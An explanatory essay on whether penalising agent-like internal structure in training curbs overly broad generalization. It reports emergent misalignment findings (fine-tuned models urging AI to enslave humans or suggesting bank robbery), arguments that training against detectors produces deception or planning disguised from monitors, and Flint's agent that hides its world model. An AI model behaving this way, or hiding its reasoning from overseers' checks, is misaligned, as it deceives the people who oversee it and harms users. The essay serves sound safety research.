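# Whether penalising agent-like internal structure prevents overly broad generalization

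## The proposal to penalise agent-like structure, and the objection to it

Overly broad generalization happens when an AI system carries an ability or trait that it learned in one domain into domains where its designers did not want it. One proposed remedy is to penalise agent-like internal structure, which means roughly a model of the world, a planning process that uses it, and a representation of a goal. This structural penalty is either a term in the training objective or a rule for choosing among finished models, and it disfavours models that score high on some measure of that structure. The main objection is that training still rewards good performance, so it may produce a model that generalizes just as broadly, in a form that is harder to recognise.

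### How training works

The systems in question are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how developers specify an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm searches for parameters that do well on the objective.

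The objective is usually a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. A language model has a high loss when it gives a low probability to the word that comes next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the software works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then nudges all the parameters in the direction that lowers it.

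The network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called internal activations, between input and output. An ordinary loss depends only on the output, so training constrains the activations only through their effect on the output. Two networks can reach the same loss with very different activations.

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training that starts from a finished network and uses a smaller, more specific set of examples. Situations within the range of the training data are in-domain, and all others are out-of-domain.

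A developer who wants something besides good performance can add it to the loss:

L = task loss + λ × penalty

The coefficient λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect, and as λ grows, training gives up more performance on the task to reduce the penalty. Engineers have long used this form for regularization, which is any pressure in training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A common version penalises large parameters. A structural penalty replaces parameter size with a score for internal structure. If the score is not smooth enough for gradient descent, developers can instead train many models and keep the ones that score lowest.

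### Two forms of overly broad generalization

Developers mostly want models to generalize, since a model that could only repeat its training examples would be of little use. Generalization is overly broad only when it goes beyond what developers wanted, which happens in two ways that need separate treatment.

In one form of overly broad generalization, a model's competence extends to unintended domains. Competence here means how well a model performs a task, whatever goes on inside it. In *AGI ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method for driving a red car also works for a blue one. His general point was that the best problem-solving methods also solve problems that the designers would rather leave unsolved.

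In the other form, a trait or a goal spreads. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which a developer trains an agent to reach doors in mazes, and all the doors in training happen to be red. Going to doors and going to red things therefore earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may walk skilfully to a red object. Its navigation skill has carried over to the new maze along with a goal that nobody intended.

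The best-known real case of a spreading trait is emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it was trained to, but it also gave misaligned answers around 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, where the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also lists praise for Nazis, lies about matters of fact and dangerous medical advice among the behaviours.

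Training on bad advice can cause the same broad misalignment as training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI, then replaced the code with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every data set produced broad misalignment. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

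Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for its own answers and has no examples to copy. A set of written examples might convey a general tone of malice, which would help explain the breadth of the effect, but a single score per answer carries very little information. They suggest that training may draw on a representation the model already had. They also note that the result is odd because the concept that describes the training task ("producing insecure code") differs from the one that describes the outcome ("being generally evil").

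The effect also appears in newer work. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that, on 168 out-of-domain prompts, models gave misaligned answers at rates of 26.8% after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% after finance data and 27.3% after sports data.

Emergent misalignment is broad but uneven. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt lay from the fine-tuning data, using the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, answers to more distant prompts tended to be less misaligned. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. This figure probably overstates the relationship, since they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network. Still, the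 same calculation on models without the bad fine-tuning gave a correlation close to zero, so the pattern comes from the training. Some models misbehave only on prompts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found models that seemed aligned on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the format of the code they had trained on. Any single percentage for emergent misalignment therefore depends heavily on which questions the researchers asked.

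### The proposal

The usual reason for penalising internal structure, even though the complaint is about behaviour, is that developers can only observe behaviour on the inputs they try. *Behavior versus structure*, an explanatory note from researchers who study the foundations of agency, states that agent-like behaviour on some inputs does not imply that the behaviour will continue on others, while agent-like structure does. The mechanism inside the system determines its response to every input, including untested ones.

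In a 2024 talk, *What structure is and why it matters*, Alex Altair made the related argument that capability is necessary but not sufficient for an AI system to be dangerous. Data centres use enormous amounts of computation and data to serve images, yet nobody considers them a threat. People worry about something in a system's internal organisation, which they try to describe with phrases like "goal-directed" or "doing search on the inside". If Altair is right, a developer might hope to keep much of the capability while removing the organisation that makes the system dangerous.

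Supporters of the penalty hope it would limit both forms of overly broad generalization. A world model and a planner would let a system stay competent outside its training domain, because together they can work out a good action in a situation that the training data never contained. A represented goal would make the system pursue the same outcome in every situation. Supporters therefore expect that weakening these parts would keep the model closer to the domain it trained in.

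The idea goes back at least to Hubinger and colleagues, who were concerned with learned search, a process inside a trained network that compares possible plans or actions and selects one. They called a network that does this a mesa-optimizer. Its search might serve the wrong goal. They noted that developers might avoid this problem altogether by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising, and they wanted to know which conditions produce mesa-optimizers, partly so that developers could discourage their development.

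Evan Hubinger's essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, also from 2019, comes closer to an actual penalty. In its main scheme, an adversary describes situations in which the model might behave unacceptably, and an overseer who can inspect the model's internals estimates how likely that is. Training then uses the estimate as an "unacceptability penalty". The essay also considers training a model that has only a world model, with no optimization procedure or objective. Developers would build the network with only a predictive part, use inspection tools to verify that no search had formed inside it, and reward it during training for being easy to inspect. A human would then consult the world model and choose the actions. Hubinger worried about whether this design could compete with systems that choose actions for themselves.

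### The objection as an argument

The objection to structural penalties has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Competent generalization tends to come with agent-like structure.
2. A structural penalty acts on a measure of that structure, and not on breadth itself.
3. Training still rewards competence.
4. There are equally competent models that score low on the measure.
5. So training can find models that are as broad as before and harder to recognise.

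Both sides accept premise 1, that competent generalization tends to come with agent-like structure. Without it, there would be little reason to expect a structural penalty to narrow generalization. The informal argument for the premise, from Hubinger and colleagues, is that search only has to find a good action for the situation at hand, whereas a fixed rule of thumb has to work in every situation the network will meet. But "tends to" is vague. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Altair wrote that the general claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure was not yet precise enough to count as a conjecture.

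The gap between a measure and its target, in premise 2, comes from how training works. Gradient descent can only act on something a computer can calculate, so the developer has to supply a number as a proxy for agent-like structure, which is itself a proxy for how broadly the system generalizes. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about this gap, and says in his essay that current methods offer no general way to put a particular inner property into a system or to verify that it is there.

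Premise 4 requires alternatives, and there is a simple mathematical reason to think they exist. *Behavior versus structure* points out that infinitely many algorithms compute any computable function. For example, doubling a number gives the same answer as adding it to itself, and quicksort and bubblesort produce the same sorted list by different steps. The extreme case is a giant table that lists the right action for every possible history of observations. It contains no planner, but it behaves exactly as well as the planner whose choices it records. Altair notes that no real system could be such a table, since its size grows exponentially with the number of time steps. The objection therefore also needs the low-scoring models to fit into a network of realistic size and to be reachable by gradient descent through small improvements from its starting point.

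Some invented numbers show how the pieces fit together. Suppose training could end at any of three models, and λ is 0.1.

| Model | Task loss | Score on the measure | Total loss | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recognisable planner | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.29 | broad |
| B: same abilities, unfamiliar form | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.22 | broad |
| C: narrow rules of thumb | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.31 | narrow |

A has the lowest task loss, but adding the penalty gives B the lowest total loss. The developers then see the structure score fall from 0.9 to 0.1 while breadth stays the same. They wanted C, but raising λ will not produce it, because B and C have the same structure score, B does the task better, and the total loss does not include breadth.

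The example also shows where the argument could fail. If model B does not exist, or gradient descent cannot reach it, a large enough λ does select C. The same happens if C can match B on the training task and some other training pressure favours C.

### Where the reasoning comes from

Yudkowsky stated the core of the objection in his 2022 essay. He was writing about a detector of "unaligned thoughts", a broader and vaguer target than agent-like structure. He said that training against such a detector is partly training for more aligned thoughts and partly training for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He summarised the point as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The same reasoning applies to a measure of structure. The score falls if the planner gets weaker, but it also falls if the planner stays as strong and its activations change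 so that the measure no longer detects it. Gradient descent will follow either route, or some mixture of the two. By saying "partly", Yudkowsky conceded that some of the pressure does what the designers intended, but he didn't estimate how much.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, made a different argument in 2023, using deception as his example. If developers train a model until it reliably breaks off any line of thought that looks deceptive, the model still has general skills, such as checking a plan for obstacles, restating a hard problem in more abstract terms, solving it there and translating the solution back. None of these is deceptive, and each helps with ordinary work. But if misleading the operators would help with the task, that is a fact about the world, and general skills are good for finding and using such facts. Together, they can lead the model to a misleading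 plan without any of the thoughts it was trained to break off. Training the skills away would cripple the model. Soares thought the problem might be solvable, but only with a far better understanding of the model's thinking than people who propose simply to penalise deception seem to expect.

Unlike Yudkowsky's mechanism, Soares's doesn't need training pressure against the detector. The detector can be right about everything it saw in training, and the problem can arise later, when the model combines its skills in a way that never came up in training. The same argument would apply to a structural penalty even if it succeeded in removing the planner from a language model. The model would still be able to predict what follows from an action, say which of two outcomes is better, and break a job into steps, because all of these lower the task loss. A model that writes out its reasoning as it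 works could then plan by combining these skills in its written reasoning.

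## What agent-like structure is and how it could be measured

A developer who wants to penalise agent-like structure needs a definition precise enough to compute a score from. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and treated finding good definitions of both terms as part of the problem. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, a note from the research group behind Altair's 2024 essay, describes the idea as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure.

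Behaviour here means a system's effect on the world. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair calls behaviour agent-like when the system makes events go a certain way rather than the way they would have gone by default. Behaviour is more agent-like when the outcome is more specific. Structure is the process inside the system that produces this effect. An observer can see the behaviour by watching the environment, but has to look inside the system to find the structure.

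### Two definitions

Altair's working definition of agent-like structure has three parts. A world model starts with no information about which world the system is in and updates as observations arrive. A planning module finds candidate actions and uses the world model to predict where each one leads. A representation of values then determines which predicted outcome is best, and the system takes the matching action. Altair presents this as a hypothesis and expects that many other structures that resemble it, but don't fit it exactly, also perform well.

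John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) has a stricter definition. The planner, which Wentworth calls a search process, takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. It need not list every possible action. But it must interact with the rest of the system only through the goal and the plan, so that someone who knew both would learn nothing more about the rest of the system by studying the planner's inner workings. The world model must be isolated in the same way. It takes in observations and answers the planner's queries, though Wentworth leaves open what those queries look like. Random noise, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit, may cross these boundaries as long as it carries no information.

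Wentworth asked for a proof that any system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of states very probably has this structure. A proof that the system merely behaves as if it had the structure "gets no credit".

The effect of a penalty depends on which definition it uses. Under Wentworth's definition, a network could lower its score by mixing its planner and world model together while keeping the abilities of both. This would not lower its score under Altair's looser definition, but that definition is much harder to turn into a formula.

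### Hard cases

The giant table of actions from the previous section, usually called a lookup table, has no agent-like structure under either definition. An observer can sometimes rule it out by size alone. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) calculates the minimum size of such a table. To cover M tested inputs, a table needs N = 2M entries, one for each input and one for each output. If all the entries differ, even the best compression leaves each at log₂ N bits, so the table needs at least N × log₂ N bits. A program that computes the outputs instead of storing them stays the same length however many inputs the observer tests.

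Suppose, for example, that a program is 10,000 bits long and gives the right output for 502 inputs, and that all 1,004 input and output strings are different. A table would need about 10,011 bits, so the program cannot be a table. This calculation is less useful for a large neural network. If a network has 20 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the observer needs nearly five billion test inputs, and even then the result only excludes a pure table. One reader of the essay pointed out that almost all real programs mix computation with looking things up.

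Altair's second test case is a maze solver that always keeps to the left wall. This rule solves every loop-free maze without modelling the maze or comparing plans. Altair concludes that good performance is evidence of structure only when the environments are varied enough. This slightly favours the proposal, because a network can be fully competent on a narrow enough task without any agent-like structure, so penalising that structure need not reduce performance.

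In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Alex Flint, another researcher on the theory of agents, suggested a pathogen as a possible counterexample. A virus released into a large population steers many people into coughing, yet it contains no planner. Another commenter replied that the virus does not do this robustly, because immune systems adapt and people invent vaccines. If the virus evolves in response, evolution is doing the steering.

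Evolution is harder to classify. DNA carries information about the environment, and natural selection resembles very short-sighted planning, but neither has a clear location. Flint illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary factory. Every day a computer sends out simple robots that cannot plan, records which ones collected the most of some resource, and builds more like them. Nothing in the factory looks like a world model or a planner. Flint then imagines speeding up the process. The computer uses video from the robots to train a predictor of how well any given robot program would do, and searches for the program with the best prediction. The predictor is plainly a world model and the search is plainly a planner, although both were added to speed up a process that had neither in recognisable form.

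### A degree of agent structure

Cases like the factory suggest that agent-like structure is a matter of degree. Altair's essay assigns a degree of agent structure to each policy, meaning any system that turns observations into actions, whether or not it is an agent. An ideal agent would score 1 and a lookup table perhaps 0.

Altair then imagines running every policy in every environment of some varied class and discarding the ones that perform badly. Altair also discards every policy whose description is longer than some limit, which removes the lookup tables. The hope is to prove that the survivors must have a certain amount of structure:

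degree of structure ≥ f(size, running time, shortfall from ideal performance)

The function f should rise towards 1 as the running time grows, the shortfall shrinks and the size limit tightens. The size limit can't go below the length of an actual agent, or no policy that performs well would be left. With such a theorem, someone who knew a model's parameter count, running time and performance could calculate the least structure it must contain. A developer could also work out how much structure a perfectly accurate structural penalty could remove before performance fell.

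This is not yet a conjecture, because most of the definitions are missing, including that of the degree of structure. The essay only specifies what type of object each symbol stands for. Altair also allows that some policies might reach perfect performance in the limit with no agent structure, and would find a proof of that just as exciting. Such a result would be an extreme version of premise 4, that some equally competent models score low on the measure.

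### Flint's agent without a stored world model

Flint also gave a more direct argument for premise 4. It starts with an agent that has separate parts: it fits a world model to its observations, then searches for a plan that does well according to the model. Flint assumes that both steps are some kind of gradient descent, and replaces them with a single loop:

1. Start with any plan.
2. Sample a number of possible world models.
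3. Score each one by how well it meets the original agent's modelling objective.
4. For each sampled model, adjust the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it if that model were true. Make the adjustment larger for models with better scores.
5. Go back to step 2 with new samples.

Suppose the agent has to decide how far to the left to aim a ball, and the wind pushes the ball either 1 metre or 3 metres to the right. Given the evidence, the weaker wind has a probability of 70%, and the agent wants to minimise its average squared error. The agent with separate parts stores the 70/30 belief and calculates that the best aim is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 metres. Flint's agent samples the two winds over and over. Each sample of the weaker wind pulls the aim towards 1 metre with weight 0.7, and each sample of the stronger wind pulls it towards 3 metres with weight 0.3. With small enough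 steps, the aim settles close to 1.6 metres, where the pulls balance. This agent stores its current aim between rounds but never stores a belief about the wind.

The general argument is that, as in stochastic gradient descent, many small, noisy steps add up to the same result as steps based on the full average, so Flint's loop should converge to the plan that the original agent would have found with an explicit probability distribution over world models. Someone with only the machine code would never find a world model in memory that represented the agent's overall beliefs, and might struggle to tell the modelling code from the planning code. Flint suspected that further mixing could make the two even harder to separate.

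This supports premise 4 because the two agents arrive at the same plans, so they generalize equally broadly, but a measure that looks for a stored or isolated world model gives the second agent a low score. However, Flint's agent still produces and scores candidate world models, even though it discards each one. If a world model is any information that can be used to predict the effects of actions, the agent has one spread across its sampling and scoring steps, and a measure sensitive enough to detect it would still give the agent a high score.

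Flint says that the disguised agent will also generally need more computation than the original, and that it matches the original only in the limit of time. A standard neural network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each output. If the disguised agent needs more steps to find an equally good plan, a network of the same size has to stop early with a worse plan, which raises its task loss.

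How much this matters depends on the alternatives. In the previous section's invented example, the task losses were 0.20 for A (the recognisable planner), 0.21 for B (the disguised one) and 0.30 for C (narrow rules of thumb). With λ at 0.1, B has the lowest total loss until its task loss reaches 0.28, where it ties with A. A developer can then raise λ until A loses to C, but B still beats C until B's own task loss reaches 0.30. The disguise therefore defeats the penalty only if it raises task loss by less than broad planning lowers it relative to narrow rules. When planning has only a small advantage, as with the simple mazes, even a modest amount of extra computation for the disguise could make the penalty work as intended.

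Nobody in the discussion knew how much efficiency realistic systems would lose if modelling and planning were not kept separate. Flint thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version of such an agent has to separate them. If that were true, removing the separation would always reduce efficiency, which would strengthen the case for the penalty. Flint's argument shows only that an agent without this separation exists, and doesn't establish whether gradient descent would ever find one.

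### What a training penalty needs

A measure of agent-like structure must meet three conditions to serve as a penalty in the training loss. It must require little computation, because the training software will calculate it at every step. It must change smoothly as the network's parameters change, so that gradient descent can reduce it, unless developers only use it to select among finished models. It must also depend on what happens inside the network. A measure based only on behaviour cannot distinguish a planner from a lookup table with the same outputs, and penalising it may amount to penalising competence.

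A high score for structure doesn't guarantee competence either. Flint noted that anyone could connect a very general modelling and planning algorithm to real sensors and motors, but it would be far too slow to do anything of interest. Its structure would still be about as agent-like as possible by either definition.

### Measures of goal-directedness

The most exact scores available measure goal-directedness, and they are behavioural. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built theirs on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps them predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's behaviour. One assumes that the system pursues a given goal with some level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible.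 The other assumes that it picks its actions at random. For a single decision with n options, the formula is

MEG = max E[log p(action) − log(1/n)]

where p is the probability that the goal-based prediction gives to the action, E is the average over what the system actually does, and the maximum is over all levels of skill.

Their simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move averages 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 50% averages ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

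MEG does well on the condition about gradients. MacDermott and colleagues calculate it by gradient ascent, and when the goal is unknown, they use a small neural network to search for the goal that best fits the behaviour. But the formula depends only on what the system does, so a lookup table that copied the mouse's behaviour would get the same score.

The score also follows competence closely. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues took a good policy and replaced a growing share of its actions with random ones. With the goal treated as unknown, the score fell from 26.1 at 10% random actions to 2.9 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. Penalising the score would therefore push a policy towards acting at random, which would work against the task loss.

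The choice of which goal to measure can completely change the result. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if the "goal" is simply to take the actions it takes. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. A system that strongly pursues a goal nobody thought to measure, however, may score low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores, for instance if they differ only in their first move but it leads them to different parts of the environment. Calculating the score requires being able to run policies in the environment, and may be intractable in large environments. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internal workings could avoid some of these problems, but in 2024 they considered the methods for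 doing so too immature.

An earlier definition is also based on behaviour, but includes behaviour under changed conditions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. In the paper's version of the mouse example, the experimenter moves the cheese or changes how slippery the ice is, makes the mouse aware of the change, and checks whether its choices change too. This test excludes systems whose behaviour is optimal only by accident, which a measure based on ordinary behaviour can wrongly count as agents.

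The definition gives unexpected results for trained systems. An existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone changed the heater into a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers counts as an agent, since they would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. A penalty based on this test could therefore fail to penalise a network that plans very well. A language model might still count as an agent if its prompt describes the change and it revises its plan in response.

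The test has a more basic problem as a training penalty, because it only classifies parts of a system as agents or non-agents and doesn't measure a degree of agency that training could gradually reduce. Its result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the method finds an agent in one description of the mouse but not in another description of essentially the same situation.

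### Modularity scores

One could test for the isolated parts that Wentworth requires by measuring how cleanly a network divides into modules. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) measures this using only the network's weights, the parameters that set the strength of connections between neurons. It treats the neurons as points in a graph and the size of each weight as the strength of a link, then divides the neurons into groups. For each group, it divides the total strength of the links leaving the group by the total strength of all its neurons' links, then adds up these ratios. A low sum means the groups are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to one another.

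The researchers also added a training term that rewards modularity. They could not use the sum directly, so they used certain eigenvalues of a matrix built from the weights, which bound how well the network can be divided and which gradient descent can optimise. They trained ten small networks with this term and ten without it to recognise handwritten digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The term made the networks more modular with little loss of accuracy. The test was this small because eigenvalues take a lot of computation for large networks.

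A method that takes less compute gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this method to reinforcement learning and adds ways to extract modules from the trained networks and work out what each module does.

So modularity scores can meet the first two conditions, at least in small networks. They do much worse on the third, because modularity isn't specific to agents. Filan and colleagues found that large image classifiers, which don't plan, were more modular than at least 99 of 100 versions of themselves with shuffled weights. A network can also have moderately high modularity in its connections but almost none in its functions, according to *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021). In that study, the functions separated reliably only when the links between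 modules were extremely sparse.

These researchers wanted more modularity because modular networks are easier to inspect. A penalty on agent-like structure in Wentworth's sense would instead push towards networks that mix modelling and planning. Flint made this change on paper, and it would make any remaining planning harder for people to find.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a network's internal activations. Of these measures, probes come closest to meeting the three conditions, because they work on the network's internals, take little compute, and usually produce an output that gradient descent can optimise.

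Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to look for both a map and a plan. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model, a grid drawn in text, with walls and a goal square, and had it choose one move at a time. They then tested whether probes could identify what was in each square from the model's activations.

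The results depended heavily on the type of probe. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, identified 39.1% of the squares correctly, while a probe with an extra layer of computation identified 75.7%. A developer who relied on the linear probe would have concluded that the model had hardly any map. Even the better probe recovered an imprecise map, but on the largest grids its best estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were less than two squares off on average.

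More powerful probes bring a different risk, because they could solve the maze themselves and lead researchers to attribute the plan to the model. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by comparing plan-reading probes with one, two and four layers. The two-layer probe did best overall, whereas accuracy should have kept improving with size if the probes were solving the maze themselves. After the model had written out its reasoning, the two-layer probe predicted its next move 66.5% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the first five moves all correctly in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for guessing. This is good evidence that the model does some rough planning ahead.

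The maps also help to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the grid the probe decoded. A purely behavioural measure would count every wrong move as a failure to pursue the goal, but many of them look more like competent pursuit based on a faulty map.

However, a model may not use the information that a probe can read from it. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes read the map, did not change the model's choice of move. The choice changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. A penalty on one layer could therefore erase the readable map without making the model worse at navigating.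 The result also depends on when the probe reads the map, since the decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% before the model's reasoning to 60% after it.

These probes reveal least about the third part of Altair's definition, the representation of values. The prompt stated the model's goal, so finding the goal square in its activations doesn't show what the model would pursue by itself. Its behaviour hinted at an influence besides the stated goal. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. They didn't probe for that association, and a developer would have to suspect it existed before training a probe to find it.

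## Whether competent generalization requires agent-like structure

Premise 1 of the objection is that competent generalization tends to come with agent-like structure. One argument for it is that when situations vary a lot, it is more efficient for training to build a search process than to prepare a response to each situation. Another comes from a recent series of theorems that derive what a system must contain from how well it performs. The theorems are far more rigorous than the efficiency argument, but they mostly concern the world model and reveal less about the inside of a network than they may seem to.

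### Why varied situations favour search

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues turn the argument from economy into a simple model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining policies, so picking one policy from 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can do this optimization in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it while it runs by searching for a good action.

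Suppose the system will face N kinds of situation, and each one needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It spends f(x) of them on building a search process that contributes x bits every time the network runs, and it spends the rest on tuning. Tuning for one situation is useless in the others, so each situation gets only 1/N of it. The search process applies in full to whichever situation comes up. Training therefore favours the x that maximises

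(P − f(x))/N + x

If P = 1000 and f(x) = x², each additional unit of search takes more bits to build than the last. With N = 2, tuning alone gives each situation 500 bits, and the best amount of search, x = 1, raises this by only half a bit to 500.5. With N = 40, tuning alone gives each situation 25 bits, and the best x is 20. Building that much search takes 400 of the 1,000 bits, and the other 600 provide 15 bits of tuning per situation. The search adds 20, for a total of 35.

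A structural penalty on search increases f(x) in this model. If it doubles f(x) to 2x², the best x at N = 40 falls from 20 to 10 and the total falls from 35 bits to 30. At N = 2, the same penalty lowers the total by only a quarter of a bit. So a penalty that acts on search does little harm to a system with a narrow job and much more to a general one. But the model contains only one kind of search, so it leaves out the possibility that training builds another kind that the penalty misses.

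Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifications. One is that every situation needs its own policy, so all mazes that the left-wall rule can solve count as one situation. They also assume that the effort needed to build search doesn't depend on N, because search is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. x is limited, since a network can do only so much computation per answer.

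In their tic-tac-toe example, simple rules are enough for perfect play, so a model gains nothing from learning to search. For chess and Go, the best programs they knew of in 2019 combined learned judgement with a tree search that programmers had written by hand. They also note that developers use far more computation to train many models than to run them, which favours tuned rules of thumb.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

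In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) replaced this kind of plausibility argument with a proof. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent always sees the current state and can reach every state from every other. For each state and action, the environment has a fixed probability of moving to each possible next state. They define a world model as an approximation of all these probabilities with limited error.

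The agent receives goals from outside. A goal can be a sequence of steps, and the number of steps is its depth, n. A goal can also include a choice, as when a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of reaching a goal falls short of the best possible agent's. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, this agent reaches it at least 72% of the time.

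An experimenter can estimate transition probabilities from behaviour alone by setting goals that offer a choice. Suppose a robot lifts wet bottles and succeeds 70% of the time. Its goal is either to press the left button and then succeed in at most k of ten lifts, or to press the right button and then succeed in more than k. The robot has to choose a button before the first lift, and it cannot influence a lift once the lift has begun. For k = 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, so a competent robot presses the right button. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 62%, so it presses the left one. From this switch between k = 6 and k = 7, the experimenter can infer that the success rate is about 70%.

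An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two options are almost equally likely, which blurs the point where it switches. Longer goals reduce the effect of this blur. Theorem 1 gives the limit on the error:

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. Even a poor agent must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. With δ = 0.9 and the same p, the limit at depth 5,001 is about 0.032. But for a rare event with p = 0.001, the limit at depth 51 with δ = 0.1 is 0.0067, more than six times p, so the agent may never have learned that the event can happen.

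The theorem holds for any agent that meets the failure rate, whatever its architecture or training, so it covers a network trained with a structural penalty. The assumption is demanding because the agent must meet the failure rate for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of these goals.

Richens and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem gives for fully competent agents.

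Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Theorem 2 shows that if an agent is optimal for every goal it must reach directly after its first action, no procedure can extract even partial information about the transition probabilities from its policy. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent that stays optimal whatever those probabilities are. World models become necessary only when goals have several steps. This somewhat favours the proposal, because a developer who needs only one-step competence could penalise a world model without necessarily reducing performance.

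An agent needs more knowledge to handle a new domain than to pursue a new goal in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues compare their result with a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changes in the environment. Suppose two features of the environment always vary together. An agent pursuing new goals there doesn't need to know which feature causes the other, because the transition probabilities are the same either way, but it does need to know if it must cope when something alters one of them. If the same holds for real systems, a model that stays competent far outside its training domain must contain a richer world model than one that only takes on new tasks within that domain.

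### Random choices, hidden states and partial competence

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) shows that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting at random if its failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that, it has to favour the better option whenever the gap between the two is large. The guarantee is weaker than for agents that never randomise. Cifuentes compares this to randomised algorithms, which often solve a problem with less mathematical insight than the best deterministic methods use.

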